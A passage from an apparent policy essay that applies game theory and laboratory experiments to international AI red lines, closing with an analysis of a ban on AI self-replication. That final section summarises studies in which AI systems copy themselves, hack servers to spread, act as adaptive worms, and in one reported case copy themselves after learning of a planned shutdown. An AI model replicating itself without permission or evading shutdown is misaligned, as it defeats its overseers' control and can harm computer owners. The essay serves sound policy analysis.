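In the RAND example with a shared cost of 3 (T = 4.6, R = 6, P = 3 and S = 1.4), complying rather than crossing gains a party 1.4 if its rival complies and loses it 1.6 if its rival crosses. Complying is therefore the better choice only if the party thinks its rival is more than 53% likely to comply. Mutual restraint is an equilibrium that both sides prefer, but a party that has no idea what its rival will do, and so gives even odds, expects 3.7 from complying and 3.8 from crossing.

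The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten called this property of the safer equilibrium risk dominance. For each equilibrium, they work out how much each player would lose by being the only one to depart from it, then multiply the two losses. The equilibrium with the larger product is risk dominant. Here that is mutual crossing, with a product of 1.6 × 1.6 = 2.56, compared with 1.4 × 1.4 = 1.96 for mutual restraint.

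The rule also applies when the countries' fears differ. If one country puts the shared cost at 4, and both know this, that country would lose 2.4 by breaking the pact. The product for restraint rises to 1.4 × 2.4 = 3.36, which makes restraint risk dominant. The less worried country still has to be 53% sure that its rival will comply, but the rival now needs to be only 40% sure.

In the RAND model, the confidence a party needs is the value of a head start divided by the shared cost, or h/c. Restraint is an equilibrium once c is above h, but it becomes risk dominant only once c is above 2h. With a head start worth 1.6, the results are as follows:

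| Shared cost c | Confidence needed | Mutual restraint is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No level is enough | Not an equilibrium |
| 2 | 80% | An equilibrium, but the riskier one |
| 3 | 53% | An equilibrium, but the riskier one |
| 4 | 40% | Risk dominant |
| 8 | 20% | Risk dominant |

Restraint therefore becomes the safer bet only when the danger reaches twice the level needed to make it an equilibrium. Between those two levels, a declaration has to give the parties real confidence in each other.

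### How a small doubt can spread

In 1993 the economists Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme showed that in what they called global games, even slight private uncertainty about payoffs can lead rational players to the risk-dominant outcome.

Suppose that neither country in the RAND example knows the shared cost exactly. Each has a private estimate that is wrong by at most 0.1. A country whose estimate is below 1.6 will cross whatever it expects its rival to do, because the head start seems worth more than the danger. A country with an estimate of 1.65 would hold back only if it were 97% sure that its rival would too. It can't be that sure, because its rival's estimate could easily be below 1.6, so it also crosses. That gives a country with an estimate of 1.7 a reason to cross, and so on for higher estimates.

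The process stops at 3.2. If every country with an estimate below some level crosses, a country exactly at that level faces about an even chance that its rival has a lower estimate and will cross. Those odds justify complying only when the cost is above 2h.

Two countries facing a true cost of 3 would therefore both cross, although both know the cost is well above 1.6 and both would gain from a pact. They would cross because they lack common knowledge of the cost. A country with an estimate of 3 knows that its rival's estimate is at least 2.8. But a rival with an estimate of 2.8 would have to allow that the first country's estimate might be as low as 2.6, and the reasoning continues down to estimates at which a country would cross whatever its rival did. More accurate estimates make each step smaller but do not end the chain.

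Above a shared cost of 3.2, the same reasoning would guarantee restraint only if a severe enough danger made countries comply whatever their rivals did. That happens in the KU Leuven model but not in the RAND model, where two countries could still end up in a race even at a shared cost of 8.

A joint scientific assessment could reduce each government's uncertainty about how dangerous the other thinks AI is, which is a separate problem from not knowing where the danger begins. If both governments publicly accept the same estimate and trust it more than their own secret ones, neither has to guess what the other believes. A declaration that AI is dangerous helps less if the governments don't share a view of how dangerous it is.

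People don't always follow this logic to its conclusion. Devetag and Ortmann describe an experiment in which groups of eight played 75 rounds of the stag hunt, with the payoff for the safe choice changing at random. When the safe choice was risk dominant, players still made the risky choice 65% of the time in the first ten rounds and about 90% in the last ten. They seem to have learned to aim for the outcome that was best for both players.

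### Whether a promise is informative

Robert Aumann doubted that players could rely on an agreement, even one that would be best for everyone. Farrell and Rabin retell the example from his *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) as a story about two hunters, Artemis and Calliope. If both hunt the stag, each gets 9, and if both hunt rabbits, each gets 7. If only one hunts the stag, she gets nothing and the other gets 8.

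Artemis promises to hunt the stag. If she means it, she wants Calliope to join her, because she will get nothing if she hunts it alone. But if she secretly plans to hunt rabbits, she still wants Calliope to hunt the stag, because she will then have the rabbits to herself and get 8 instead of 7. Artemis would make the promise in either case, so Calliope learns nothing from it.

Aumann's objection applies whenever T is above P. This ordering doesn't change the game's equilibria, but it matters a great deal for promises. In the RAND example, a country that plans to accelerate gets 4.6 (T) if its rival believes its promise and holds back, but 3 (P) if its rival accelerates too. In a race for a head start, a cheat almost always wants its rival to comply, so the objection is hard to avoid for AI red lines.

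Harsanyi and Selten had expected rational players to choose an equilibrium that was better for everyone, even if another was risk dominant. According to *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000), Harsanyi wrote in 1995 that Aumann's arguments had convinced him to rely on risk dominance alone.

Farrell and Rabin reply that a promise can change what the speaker wants to do. They call a message self-signaling if the speaker wants others to believe it only when it is true, and self-committing if the speaker would have a reason to act on it once others believed it. A promise to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma is neither. Artemis's promise is self-committing, because hunting the stag is her best choice if she thinks Calliope believes her, but it is not self-signaling. Farrell and Rabin accept that Aumann's argument has force but suspect that talk will still do a good deal to help the hunters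 coordinate. They point out that antitrust law discourages competitors from discussing prices, although an invitation to collude has the same weakness as Artemis's promise.

A penalty could remove the weakness. Suppose a country in the RAND example expected a penalty of slightly more than 1.6 for accelerating while its rival complied. T would fall just below P, so a country that planned to accelerate would no longer gain by misleading its rival. The confidence each party needs would also fall, from 53% to about 35%.

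### What promises do in the laboratory

*Communication in Coordination Games* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1992) is the best-known test of talk in a stag hunt. Players faced changing partners over 22 rounds. The safe choice always yielded 800, while the risky one yielded 1,000 if the partner also made it and nothing otherwise. In the last 11 rounds, pairs without messages never both made the risky choice. Pairs did so 53% of the time when one player could announce a plan and 90% when both could. Crawford attributes the higher rate with two-way messages to the reassurance of hearing from the other player.

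Because the safe choice paid 800 whatever the partner did, a player who planned to make it had no reason to mislead anyone. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, created a reason by making the safe choice pay 900 if the partner took the risk and 700 if not. They recruited 160 people in Manchester to play either the original game or the new one, with or without messages, for ten rounds against a new partner each time. In both games, players who could send messages usually announced the risky choice. When both players in a pair announced it, both followed through 93% of the time under the original payoffs, but only 25% of the time when players could gain by misleading their partners.

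Charness tested Aumann's objection in Barcelona with written messages from one player in each pair, and got a very different result. The table gives the share of pairs that reached the better outcome in each experiment:

| Experiment | Does a cheat gain if the partner complies? | Who sends messages | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues | No | One player | 0% | 53% |
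| Cooper and colleagues | No | Both | 0% | 90% |
| Clark and colleagues | No | Both | 2% | 70% |
| Clark and colleagues | Yes | Both | 5.5% | 18.5% |
| Charness | Yes | One player | 16% | 86% |

The payoffs don't explain the gap between the last two rows. When Charness also ran Clark and colleagues' second game with one-way written messages, 84% of pairs reached the better outcome. Charness suggests that two simultaneous messages may be harder to interpret, that a written note may be more credible than a message on a computer, or that the two groups of players expected different things of each other. None of these explanations has clear support.

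Honesty alone does not explain why the players in Barcelona kept their promises. In the stag hunts, senders and receivers both acted on a promise to take the risk about 94% of the time. In a prisoner's dilemma that Charness ran for comparison, senders usually promised to cooperate but kept the promise in only 7 of 71 cases. This supports Farrell and Rabin's distinction, since players tended to keep a promise when their partner's belief in it gave them a reason to.

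The order of choosing and speaking mattered too. When senders had to choose before writing the message, only 38% of pairs reached the better outcome, and the results were not significantly different from play without messages under the strictest statistical test. Farrell had predicted something like this, finding Aumann's argument compelling for players who choose first and speak afterwards. For red lines, this suggests that governments should make their declarations before they start the projects, because a government with a secret programme already under way is more like a player who has already chosen.

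Talk can also do harm. In Clark and colleagues' second game, one player took the risk alone in 27% of pairs without messages and in 47% of pairs with them. With a red line, this would mean that one party keeps its word while its rival crosses the line, which is the worst outcome for the party that kept its word.

### More than two parties

Pacts among several parties are harder to sustain if a single violator can cause the whole disaster. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990) studied a game with this feature in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. In groups of 14 to 16, each player picked a number from 1 to 7. A player's payoff rose as the group's lowest number rose, but fell as their own number rose. If all picked 7, each got $1.30, and if all picked 1, each got $0.70. But a player who picked 7 when someone else picked 1 got only $0.10.

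Groups quickly sank to the lowest number. Devetag and Ortmann report that when the experimenters temporarily removed the cost of picking a high number, players soon reached the best outcome, but this success did not keep them from sinking again once the cost came back. Unlike the groups, two people who stayed together could reach the best outcome, though pairs with changing partners could not.

A player choosing between 7 and 1 in this game needs at least even odds that everyone else will pick 7. With one partner, that means being 50% sure of one person. With 15 others who choose independently, it means being more than 95% sure of each of them. The same arithmetic applies to the RAND payoffs if one violator does as much damage as several:

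| Parties to the pact | Confidence needed in each of the others |
|---|---|
| 2 | 53% |
| 3 | 73% |
| 5 | 85% |
| 10 | 93% |

In *The effects of costless pre-play communication*, Blume and Ortmann (2007) let groups of nine send messages before each of eight rounds of a game with the same payoffs. Without messages, about 80% of players picked 7 in the first round, but in three of the four groups someone picked 1, and the others soon lowered their numbers. None of those groups ended with a majority picking 7, while six of the eight groups with messages did.

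However, a majority is not enough when the lowest number determines payoffs. Only one of the eight groups with messages earned the maximum of $10.40 a player, which required everyone to pick 7 in every round, and one fell to the lowest outcome. Players earned about $7.60 on average with messages, compared with $4.40 without. Blume and Ortmann also ran a game in which payoffs depended on the group's median number, so one careless player could not ruin the result. In that game, messages raised the number of groups with a majority picking 7 from two of eight to seven of eight. A declaration among many parties should therefore work better if the danger comes from widespread violations than if any one violation could be disastrous.

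Devetag and Ortmann conclude that coordination failure is probably the exception outside the laboratory, because people there can usually talk, watch each other and try again. They also cite evidence that a group can stay at a good outcome as it grows, if it grows slowly and newcomers know its history. This evidence favours starting with a pact between the United States and China and admitting other countries later. But players in these experiments lost very little by trusting the wrong partner, while a government might fear losing its independence.

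### When to add inspection

If two countries each see even odds that the other will comply, a declaration could be enough when the shared danger is more than twice the value of a head start. If the danger is smaller, trust is lower or more parties are involved, they may need inspection, which can help even if nobody punishes violators.

Suppose that after a declaration, a party thinks its rival will comply with probability p₀. Inspectors detect a violation with probability d and never raise a false alarm. If they find nothing, the party's confidence rises to

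p₀/(p₀ + (1 − p₀)(1 − d))

The table shows how likely inspectors must be to detect a violation before a clean report gives a party enough confidence to comply in the RAND example:

| Shared cost c | Confidence needed | Detection needed, starting at 50% | Detection needed, starting at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 75% | 92% |
| 3 | 53% | 13% | 71% |
| 4 | 40% | None | 50% |

If a declaration has already brought the parties close to the confidence they need, fairly weak inspection can make up the difference. Inspection has to be much stronger when there are more parties. With a shared cost of 3 and ten parties, even a party that was 80% sure that each of the others would comply would need inspectors who detect 71% of violations. The inspectors' reports also have to arrive before the party chooses, because it needs them to judge whether complying is safe.

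A government's consent to inspection can itself be evidence of its plans. Devetag and Ortmann describe experiments in which people had to pay, or win an auction, for the right to play a coordination game, and this overcame coordination failure completely. Paying made sense only for someone who expected a good outcome, and the other players could see that. A government that opens its data centres to inspectors gives up secrecy, and it loses more by doing so if it has a forbidden project to hide. Its consent is therefore better evidence than a promise that a cheating government could make as easily as an honest one.

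## Agreement when nobody knows where the danger begins

Most of the models so far treat crossing a red line as one large act, such as building superintelligence. In practice, developers tend to train a series of slightly more capable systems, and nobody knows which one would bring disaster. Climate negotiators have the same difficulty, because scientists can't say exactly how much warming would, for example, make the polar ice sheets collapse. Research on climate treaties suggests that this uncertainty can turn an assurance game back into a prisoner's dilemma, even when everyone agrees that the outcome would be catastrophic.

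### Why an unknown threshold deters less

Suppose two developers can each take one more step. The step is worth 1 to the developer that takes it, and a catastrophe would mean a loss of 60 for each developer. If both know that the next step by either will cause the catastrophe, neither wants to take it. Now suppose they know only that one of the next 100 steps will cause it, and that each step is equally likely to be the one. Taking a step then adds one percentage point to the risk, which is an expected loss of 0.6 for each developer.

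| Where the catastrophe lies | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the next step | −59 | 0 | −59 | −60 | Assurance game |
| Somewhere in the next 100 steps | 0.4 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.6 | Prisoner's dilemma |

In the second row, a developer gains 0.4 by stepping forward whatever its rival does, because half of the expected damage falls on the rival. If nothing goes wrong, the developers face much the same choice again, but the next step is slightly riskier because the range in which the catastrophe can lie has narrowed. If they judge each step by its own risk, they won't stop until they have taken about 40 steps, and the chance of reaching the catastrophe by then is 40%.

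The economist Scott Barrett worked out the general theory in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (2013). In his model, each country chooses how far to cut its emissions, and all of them suffer a catastrophe if the total cut falls short of a threshold. If everyone knows the threshold and the total only just meets it, any country that cut a little less would bring the catastrophe on itself. Meeting the threshold is therefore an equilibrium if the loss is large enough. Doing very little is also an equilibrium, because no country can prevent the catastrophe alone. Barrett writes that "nature herself enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe", so a treaty only has to steer countries to the better equilibrium.

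Countries that know the threshold may still fail to cooperate if the loss from crossing it is too small. In Barrett's example, 20 countries must together cut emissions by 600 units to avoid a catastrophe. The cuts benefit the group if each country would otherwise lose at least 50. But each country considers only its own loss, so it will keep to its share only if that loss is at least 421. If the loss falls between those figures, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma even though they know the threshold exactly.

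If countries know only that the threshold lies between 590 and 610, the loss has to be at least 590 before each will do its share of making everyone safe. If the threshold lies between 550 and 650, the loss has to be at least 3,150. These two figures come from the model's payoff formula. The paper's table gives 8,703 and 9,923, which don't follow from the formula, though both sets of numbers rise as the range widens. Uncertainty about the size of the loss doesn't have this effect, because countries that care about average outcomes use the expected loss, and falling short of a known threshold still triggers all of it.

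### Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested this theory on 400 students at the University of Magdeburg. The students played in groups of ten for real money, and the instructions did not mention climate change. Each player had €11 to spend on poker chips and could buy up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 each and ten costly ones at €1 each. Every chip bought paid all ten players €0.05. If the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, each player lost €15. Each player also had €20 that they could not spend, so nobody could end up owing money. Before buying, players proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips of their own, but neither was binding.

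Ten groups played each of four versions:

| What the players knew | Groups that avoided catastrophe | Average number of chips bought by a group |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 150, loss of €15 | 8 of 10 | 150.9 |
| Threshold of 150, loss between €10 and €20 | 10 of 10 | 155.5 |
| Threshold between 100 and 200, loss of €15 | 0 of 10 | 77.2 |
| Threshold between 100 and 200, loss between €10 and €20 | 0 of 10 | 79.9 |

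Both groups that missed a known threshold did so because one player in each bought far fewer chips than they had pledged. When the threshold was unknown, only four of the 20 groups bought enough chips to have any chance of avoiding catastrophe, and those four still faced at least an 80% chance of it.

Uncertainty about the threshold also changed how players used their promises. With a known threshold, 98% bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. When the threshold alone was uncertain, the average pledge was slightly higher, but 82% of players bought less than they had promised. Only 29% proposed the 200 chips that would have made the group safe. In a questionnaire afterwards, players said a lower target seemed more credible and so more likely to get others to contribute. As in the experiments on cheap talk, people mostly kept their promises when they had a reason to, and otherwise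 used them to influence others.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then asked how uncertain the threshold could be before players stopped cooperating. A player who withholds one costly chip saves €0.95, the chip's €1 price minus the player's own €0.05 return on it. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range, withholding the chip also adds an expected loss of €15 divided by the width of the range in chips. The loss equals the saving at a width of 15.8 chips, so cooperation should be possible below that width and fail above it.

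The researchers added three narrower ranges to two of the earlier versions, making 500 players in all. In the next table, a player who complies buys an equal share of the highest possible threshold, and one who crosses buys only the ten cheap chips. T and R are in euros and exclude the €20. In every row, P is 0 and S is negative.

| Threshold | Expected loss from withholding one chip | T | R | Game | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Players who kept their pledge |
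|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.00 | 2.25 | 12.50 | Assurance game | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | €1.50 | 9.23 | 12.25 | Assurance game | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | €0.75 | 13.20 | 12.00 | Prisoner's dilemma | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | €0.50 | 14.68 | 11.75 | Prisoner's dilemma | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | €0.15 | 18.00 | 10.00 | Prisoner's dilemma | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Cooperation partly succeeded when players knew the threshold to within about 3% either way (145–155 chips), but failed when they knew it only to within about 7% (140–160 chips). With the narrower range, six groups did not buy enough chips to guarantee safety, but they still had some chance of avoiding the danger. With the wider range, no group had any chance, because even the best one bought only 139 chips.

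### When warnings arrive late

These games had only one round of buying, whereas governments can adjust as they learn more. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports a ten-round game with 240 people in groups of six. Each player started with $40 and could pay up to $4 a round into a common fund. If the fund ended below the threshold, players lost 90% of their remaining money. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, while others knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Two further sets of groups started with that wide range, then halfway through received an unexpected warning that narrowed it.

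| What the groups knew | Average chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|
| $120 throughout | 90% |
| $0–$240 throughout | 42% |
| $0–$240, then $84–$156 | 38% |
| $0–$240, then $108–$132 | 61% |

Uncertainty did less damage here than in the one-round games. The narrow warning clearly raised contributions, but with only ten groups in each version, the improvement from 42% to 61% was not statistically significant. The warning also did not make groups cautious. Only two of the ten paid the $132 that would have made them completely safe, even though this was just $2 more per person than a fair share of $120. For AI, this suggests that better tests of where dangerous capabilities begin could help an agreement even if they arrive late, but that they would have to be precise.

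### Danger that builds up step by step

In Fernández Domingos and Han's AI race experiment, published in July 2026, each choice of Unsafe development adds a little to a player's risk, and there is no threshold. Of the 471 people recruited online, 340 completed the experiment. Each pair played at least five rounds, and after that every round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had advanced further won 100 points, worth £2. Only the winner then risked losing everything they had earned in the race. The probability of that loss was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%.

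A single round is a deadlock game (T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6), but the risk that accumulates over a race can change the type of game. The next table compares a player who always chooses Safe with one who always chooses Unsafe, in a race of average length. It includes a 30% cap, which the researchers did not test.

| Cap on the risk | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock |
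| 30% | 85.1 | 59 | 47.6 | 5.4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 60% | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Assurance game |
| 90% | 12.2 | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Assurance game |

The race becomes a prisoner's dilemma when the cap passes about 13% and an assurance game at about 51.5%. But players don't have to make the same choice in every round. With a 90% cap and a rival who always chooses Safe, a player who chooses Unsafe once in nine rounds wins the whole prize at a 10% risk. That is worth about 99 points, compared with 59 for staying safe, even though always choosing Unsafe against this rival would be a very bad choice. An agreement that deters an all-out race may therefore still fail to prevent a single violation.

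Participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time with the 10% cap and 56% with both the 60% and 90% caps. The difference between the lowest cap and the other two was statistically significant, though the researchers added the 10% version after seeing their first results. It is harder to explain why the 60% and 90% caps produced the same rate. Under the payoffs in the table, a player choosing between the two fixed courses would need to be 68% sure that the rival would stay safe for staying safe to be the better choice with the 60% cap, but only 3% sure with the 90% cap.

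The rival's last move affected choices more than the cap did. The odds of an Unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after a rival had chosen Unsafe. People who chose Unsafe in the first round also tended to do so later. Participants' willingness to take risks, measured in a separate gambling task, did not predict their choices in the race, and Barrett and Dannenberg's 2012 experiment also found no effect of risk aversion. Because players in the race knew their own risk exactly, the race experiment is evidence about gradual danger, not about an unknown threshold.

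### Whether small stakes are a fair test

An obvious objection to all these experiments is that the stakes were small and the losses reversible. A student could earn back a lost €15, but a government that lost control of an AI system might never regain it. By Barrett and Dannenberg's formula, a larger loss makes cooperation possible under more uncertainty. If the catastrophe had cost each player €95 instead of €15, even the range from 100 to 200 would have produced an assurance game.

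However, the gain from taking one more step is also larger outside the laboratory. An agreement can tolerate a range equal to the loss from a catastrophe divided by that gain, so multiplying both by a million would leave the range unchanged. The objection succeeds only if the loss grows by more than the gain, which may well be true for someone who regards human extinction as worse than any gain is good. Barrett discusses an extreme version of this view, based on work by the economist Martin Weitzman, in which the expected loss is infinite. Each country would then do everything it could to reduce the risk without waiting for the others, and no agreement would be necessary. Barrett doubts that people value outcomes this way.

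Laboratory conditions were also easier in some respects, because the players all faced the same payoffs and knew the range in which the danger could begin and the odds. Nobody can give governments an agreed range for AI. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* (2024) notes that experiments have had mixed results on whether groups do worse when they know neither the danger point nor the odds.

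### A line in place of the threshold

Since nobody knows the real threshold, governments could agree on a line and act as if it were the threshold. Climate negotiators tried this in Copenhagen in 2009, when they adopted a limit of 2°C of warming and described it as the scientific view. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that the negotiators wanted science to set the limit because a limit chosen by politicians would not have been credible. But scientists did not agree on where the danger began, and the emissions cuts that countries then pledged were almost certainly too small to keep warming below 2°C. If a government knows that the line is a guess, it can expect that going slightly past it will probably do no harm.

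Crossing the line must therefore trigger some other consequence. Barrett jokes that a "Doomsday Machine", programmed to set off a catastrophe at a fixed level of greenhouse gases, would solve the problem. Trade restrictions are a more practical substitute. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, restricts trade with countries that stay outside it, and Barrett argues that this turned a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. In the poker-chip game with the widest range of possible thresholds, a player gains €8 by buying only the cheap chips while everyone else complies. An expected penalty of slightly more than €8 would remove that gain, even if the threshold remained just as uncertain.

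A penalty of this kind works only if inspectors can tell which side of the line a party is on. Suppose that one more step is worth 1 to a developer and that the penalty for passing the line is 20. If inspectors can measure the line exactly, the penalty for crossing it far outweighs the gain. If their tests are so imprecise that the penalty is equally likely to begin at any of 40 steps, one more step adds an expected penalty of only 0.5, and the developer takes it. A vague line has the same weakness as an unknown threshold. Inspectors can measure the computing power used to train a system more easily than they can judge how dangerous the system is, so a limit on computing power deters small violations better than a limit on danger does.

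The parties also have to believe that crossing the line matters, though they may not need to be certain. In *Cooperation in the face of thresholds, risk, and uncertainty*, Rocha, Schill and colleagues (2020) ran a fishing game with 256 fishers on Colombia's Caribbean coast, who earned roughly a day's wage by playing. Three sets of groups knew that after a climate shock, the stock would recover much more slowly if it fell below 28 fish. One set knew that the shock had happened, another knew that it had a 50% chance of happening in each round, and the third knew only that the chance was somewhere between 10% and 90%. All three took fewer fish than groups that faced no such danger, and cooperation did not break down. The reduction was largest when the chance was 50%. These fishers knew where the line was and were unsure, at most, whether crossing it would hurt. A well-measured red line would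 put governments in the same position.

One candidate for such a line is the edge of what developers have already done without disaster. *Threatening Thresholds* (Diekert, 2015) models several players who share a resource that collapses if their total use passes an unknown level, but who know that their present use is safe. They go beyond it at most once, and the more valuable the safe level is, the less far they go. Even self-interested players can therefore settle on caution. For AI, this favours drawing the line early, while the systems already used without disaster are still valuable compared with the expected gains from the next step. A country that is behind may see less value in stopping there.

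## The ban on self-replication

A ban on self-replication can cover three things: building a system that can copy itself, letting a system copy itself without permission, and letting a system improve itself or design its successor. The Beijing scientists' wording covers all three, because it rules out any "ability" to copy or improve without human approval and assistance. The World Economic Forum article first mentions "unauthorized self-replication", but says in its list of examples that AI systems "must not autonomously create copies of themselves", which could forbid copying that the system's owner had approved. Developers' reasons for complying differ between the three versions, so an agreement that combines them may fail because nobody wants to comply with one of them.

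### What AI systems can already do

In December 2024, Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that AI had already crossed this red line (*Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*). They built two systems, one on a freely available model from Meta and the other on one from Alibaba, and told each to start a second copy of itself on the computer it was running on. The system with Meta's model succeeded in five of ten trials, and the one with Alibaba's in nine.

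The test was easy because the systems already had access to their own files and didn't have to break into anything, pay for anything or avoid detection. Ten trials each is also a small sample. Because the researchers had asked for the copies, the test showed that the systems could copy themselves without help, but not that they would do so without permission. That may be enough to cross the line as the Beijing scientists drew it, but it would not break a ban on unauthorised copying.

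The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests some of the harder steps separately. Its RepliBench tests, published in 2025, include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud provider. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on a set of 11 tasks, while two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025. The models were better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing themselves on new machines and staying there, and AISI thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and rated the evidence for autonomous replication "Speculative" because the two studies it assessed conflicted.

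*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a study from Palisade Research, tested the steps together. Models had to break into a server, copy an AI system onto it and get the copy running. Between models released in 2025 and those released in early 2026, the success rate rose from 6% to 81% for Anthropic and from 0% to 33% for OpenAI, excluding runs in which the model refused the task. If refusals count as failures, Anthropic's newer models succeeded 72% of the time and OpenAI's 15%.

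The Anthropic and OpenAI models could not access their own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so they copied an open-weight model, one that anyone can download. But a fairly small open-weight model copied itself in a third of the runs in which it did not refuse. In a separate demonstration, it spread from one machine to three others, across three continents, in under three hours. The targets had one simple weakness and no further defences, and the researchers told the models where to find them. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding poorly protected servers with chips powerful enough to run the model.

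Two other studies suggest that this obstacle is shrinking. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) released an AI-driven worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer, on an isolated network of 33 machines. In a week it infected 62% of them on average, including weak devices that relied on more powerful infected machines for reasoning. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) at Anthropic found that small models could already complete many of the steps on their own but made mistakes when combining them. A larger open-weight model, GLM-5.2, reached all eight machines on a simulated network in four of five trials. If small models keep improving at their past rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026.

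Critics think this last study made copying too easy for the models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, quotes the software executive Gregory Kurtzer, who called the experiment "engineered to succeed" because the researchers had told the programs to spread and the target machines required no login. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) adds that the model directing the copying ran on a separate server, because the simulated devices were too small for it. The experiment therefore did not show an AI system running entirely on cheap devices.

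In nearly all these tests, someone had told the system to replicate. There is much less evidence that systems would do so unasked. Air and colleagues note that AISI saw no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations. But a follow-up to the Fudan study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), describes cases in which a system working on something else learned that people planned to shut it down and copied itself to another machine.

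### Copying without permission

An AI company can already run as many copies of its system as customers will pay for. A copy that escapes onto someone else's computer brings in no revenue, and it may give whoever controls that computer the company's most valuable trade secret. The company could also face lawsuits, and it would suffer along with everyone else if runaway copies disrupted the internet. Its gain from crossing the line is the money and time it saves on containment, such as monitoring its systems and testing them for longer before release.

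Suppose that ordinary deployment with good containment is worth 10 to each of two developers. If a developer drops containment, its system escapes. This costs that developer 2 in lost secrets and legal claims, and costs both developers 3 each in general damage. A second escape adds nothing to the general damage, because both systems would spread to the same badly protected computers. The game then depends on how much a developer saves by dropping containment:

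| Saving from dropping containment | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 10 | 6 | 7 | Harmony game |
| 4 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 7 | Assurance game |

In both rows R is above T, because letting its own system escape costs a developer 5 and saves it less than that. With a saving of 1, S is also above P. A developer whose rival's system has already escaped still has no reason to lose its own secrets. With a saving of 4, P is above S, because the general damage has already happened and containment now costs more than the 2 it protects. The harmony game becomes an assurance game at a saving of 2. (If a second escape doubled the general damage, it would remain a harmony game up to a saving of 5.)

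If the saving is above 5, a developer does better by crossing whatever its rival does. The limit may be much lower because an escape is not certain. If dropping containment led to an escape only one time in ten, the expected losses would be a tenth as large, and a saving of just over 0.5 would make crossing the better choice. The case for a self-sustaining ban therefore requires either that dropping containment saves little or that developers believe a poorly contained system might escape.

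Containment is difficult for a developer that publishes its model's weights, because the developer cannot monitor or recall downloaded copies, and users can remove the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. To be sure of complying with a ban on unauthorised copying, such a developer would have to keep its weights private or publish only models too weak to replicate themselves, so the ban would in effect prohibit it from publishing any model with the ability to copy itself.

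A state may even want a system that spreads by itself. Guan and colleagues cite the damage done by two ordinary worms in 2017. WannaCry disrupted Britain's health service, and NotPetya caused more than $10 billion in damage. An AI-driven worm could adapt its attack to each machine, and because it runs on stolen computers, each new infection would cost the attacker almost nothing. Air and colleagues argue that groups aligned with states have reasons to use such tools, including espionage and evading sanctions. Their argument is about motives and isn't evidence that any state has such a programme, but a state that values these uses highly enough has T above R. Fear that the worm would spread to its own networks might restrain such a state, though less so if the state trusted its ability to steer the worm.

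A ban on copying "without explicit human approval" might not cover a military officer who launches a worm, because the officer has approved the copying. A ban that required permission from the owner of each computer would cover the attack, but it would also forbid operations that intelligence agencies may want to carry out. Companies might keep to a rule against accidental escapes even if governments could not agree on cyber weapons, which is a reason to negotiate the two separately.

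### The ability to copy

A ban on the ability to copy is harder to sustain, because the skills involved have many other uses. A system that can copy itself must navigate an unfamiliar computer, install software, fix errors and carry out a long plan. Customers pay for AI agents that can do these things. In the 2025 Fudan study, 11 of 32 systems replicated themselves, and success rose from 10% to 70% as the models grew from 14 billion to 123 billion parameters. The ability appeared only in models above a certain score on a test of general skills, and it correlated most strongly with reasoning, language and following instructions.

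Self-replication can also be part of an AI agent's assigned work. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test in which an agent has to keep a service running as demand changes, which may involve starting more copies of itself. The paper treats spreading without explicit authorisation as more serious. A strict ban on the ability to self-replicate would rule out useful agents as well as dangerous ones.

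Suppose again that two developers get 10 each if both comply, this time by selling less capable systems. A developer that sells a fully capable system earns 4 more, and takes another 3 in business from its rival if the rival complies. Each fully capable system on the market also exposes both developers to some danger.

| Expected loss to each developer from each capable system | T | R | P | S | Game |
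|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 10 | 12 | 6 | Deadlock |
| 3 | 14 | 10 | 8 | 4 | Prisoner's dilemma |

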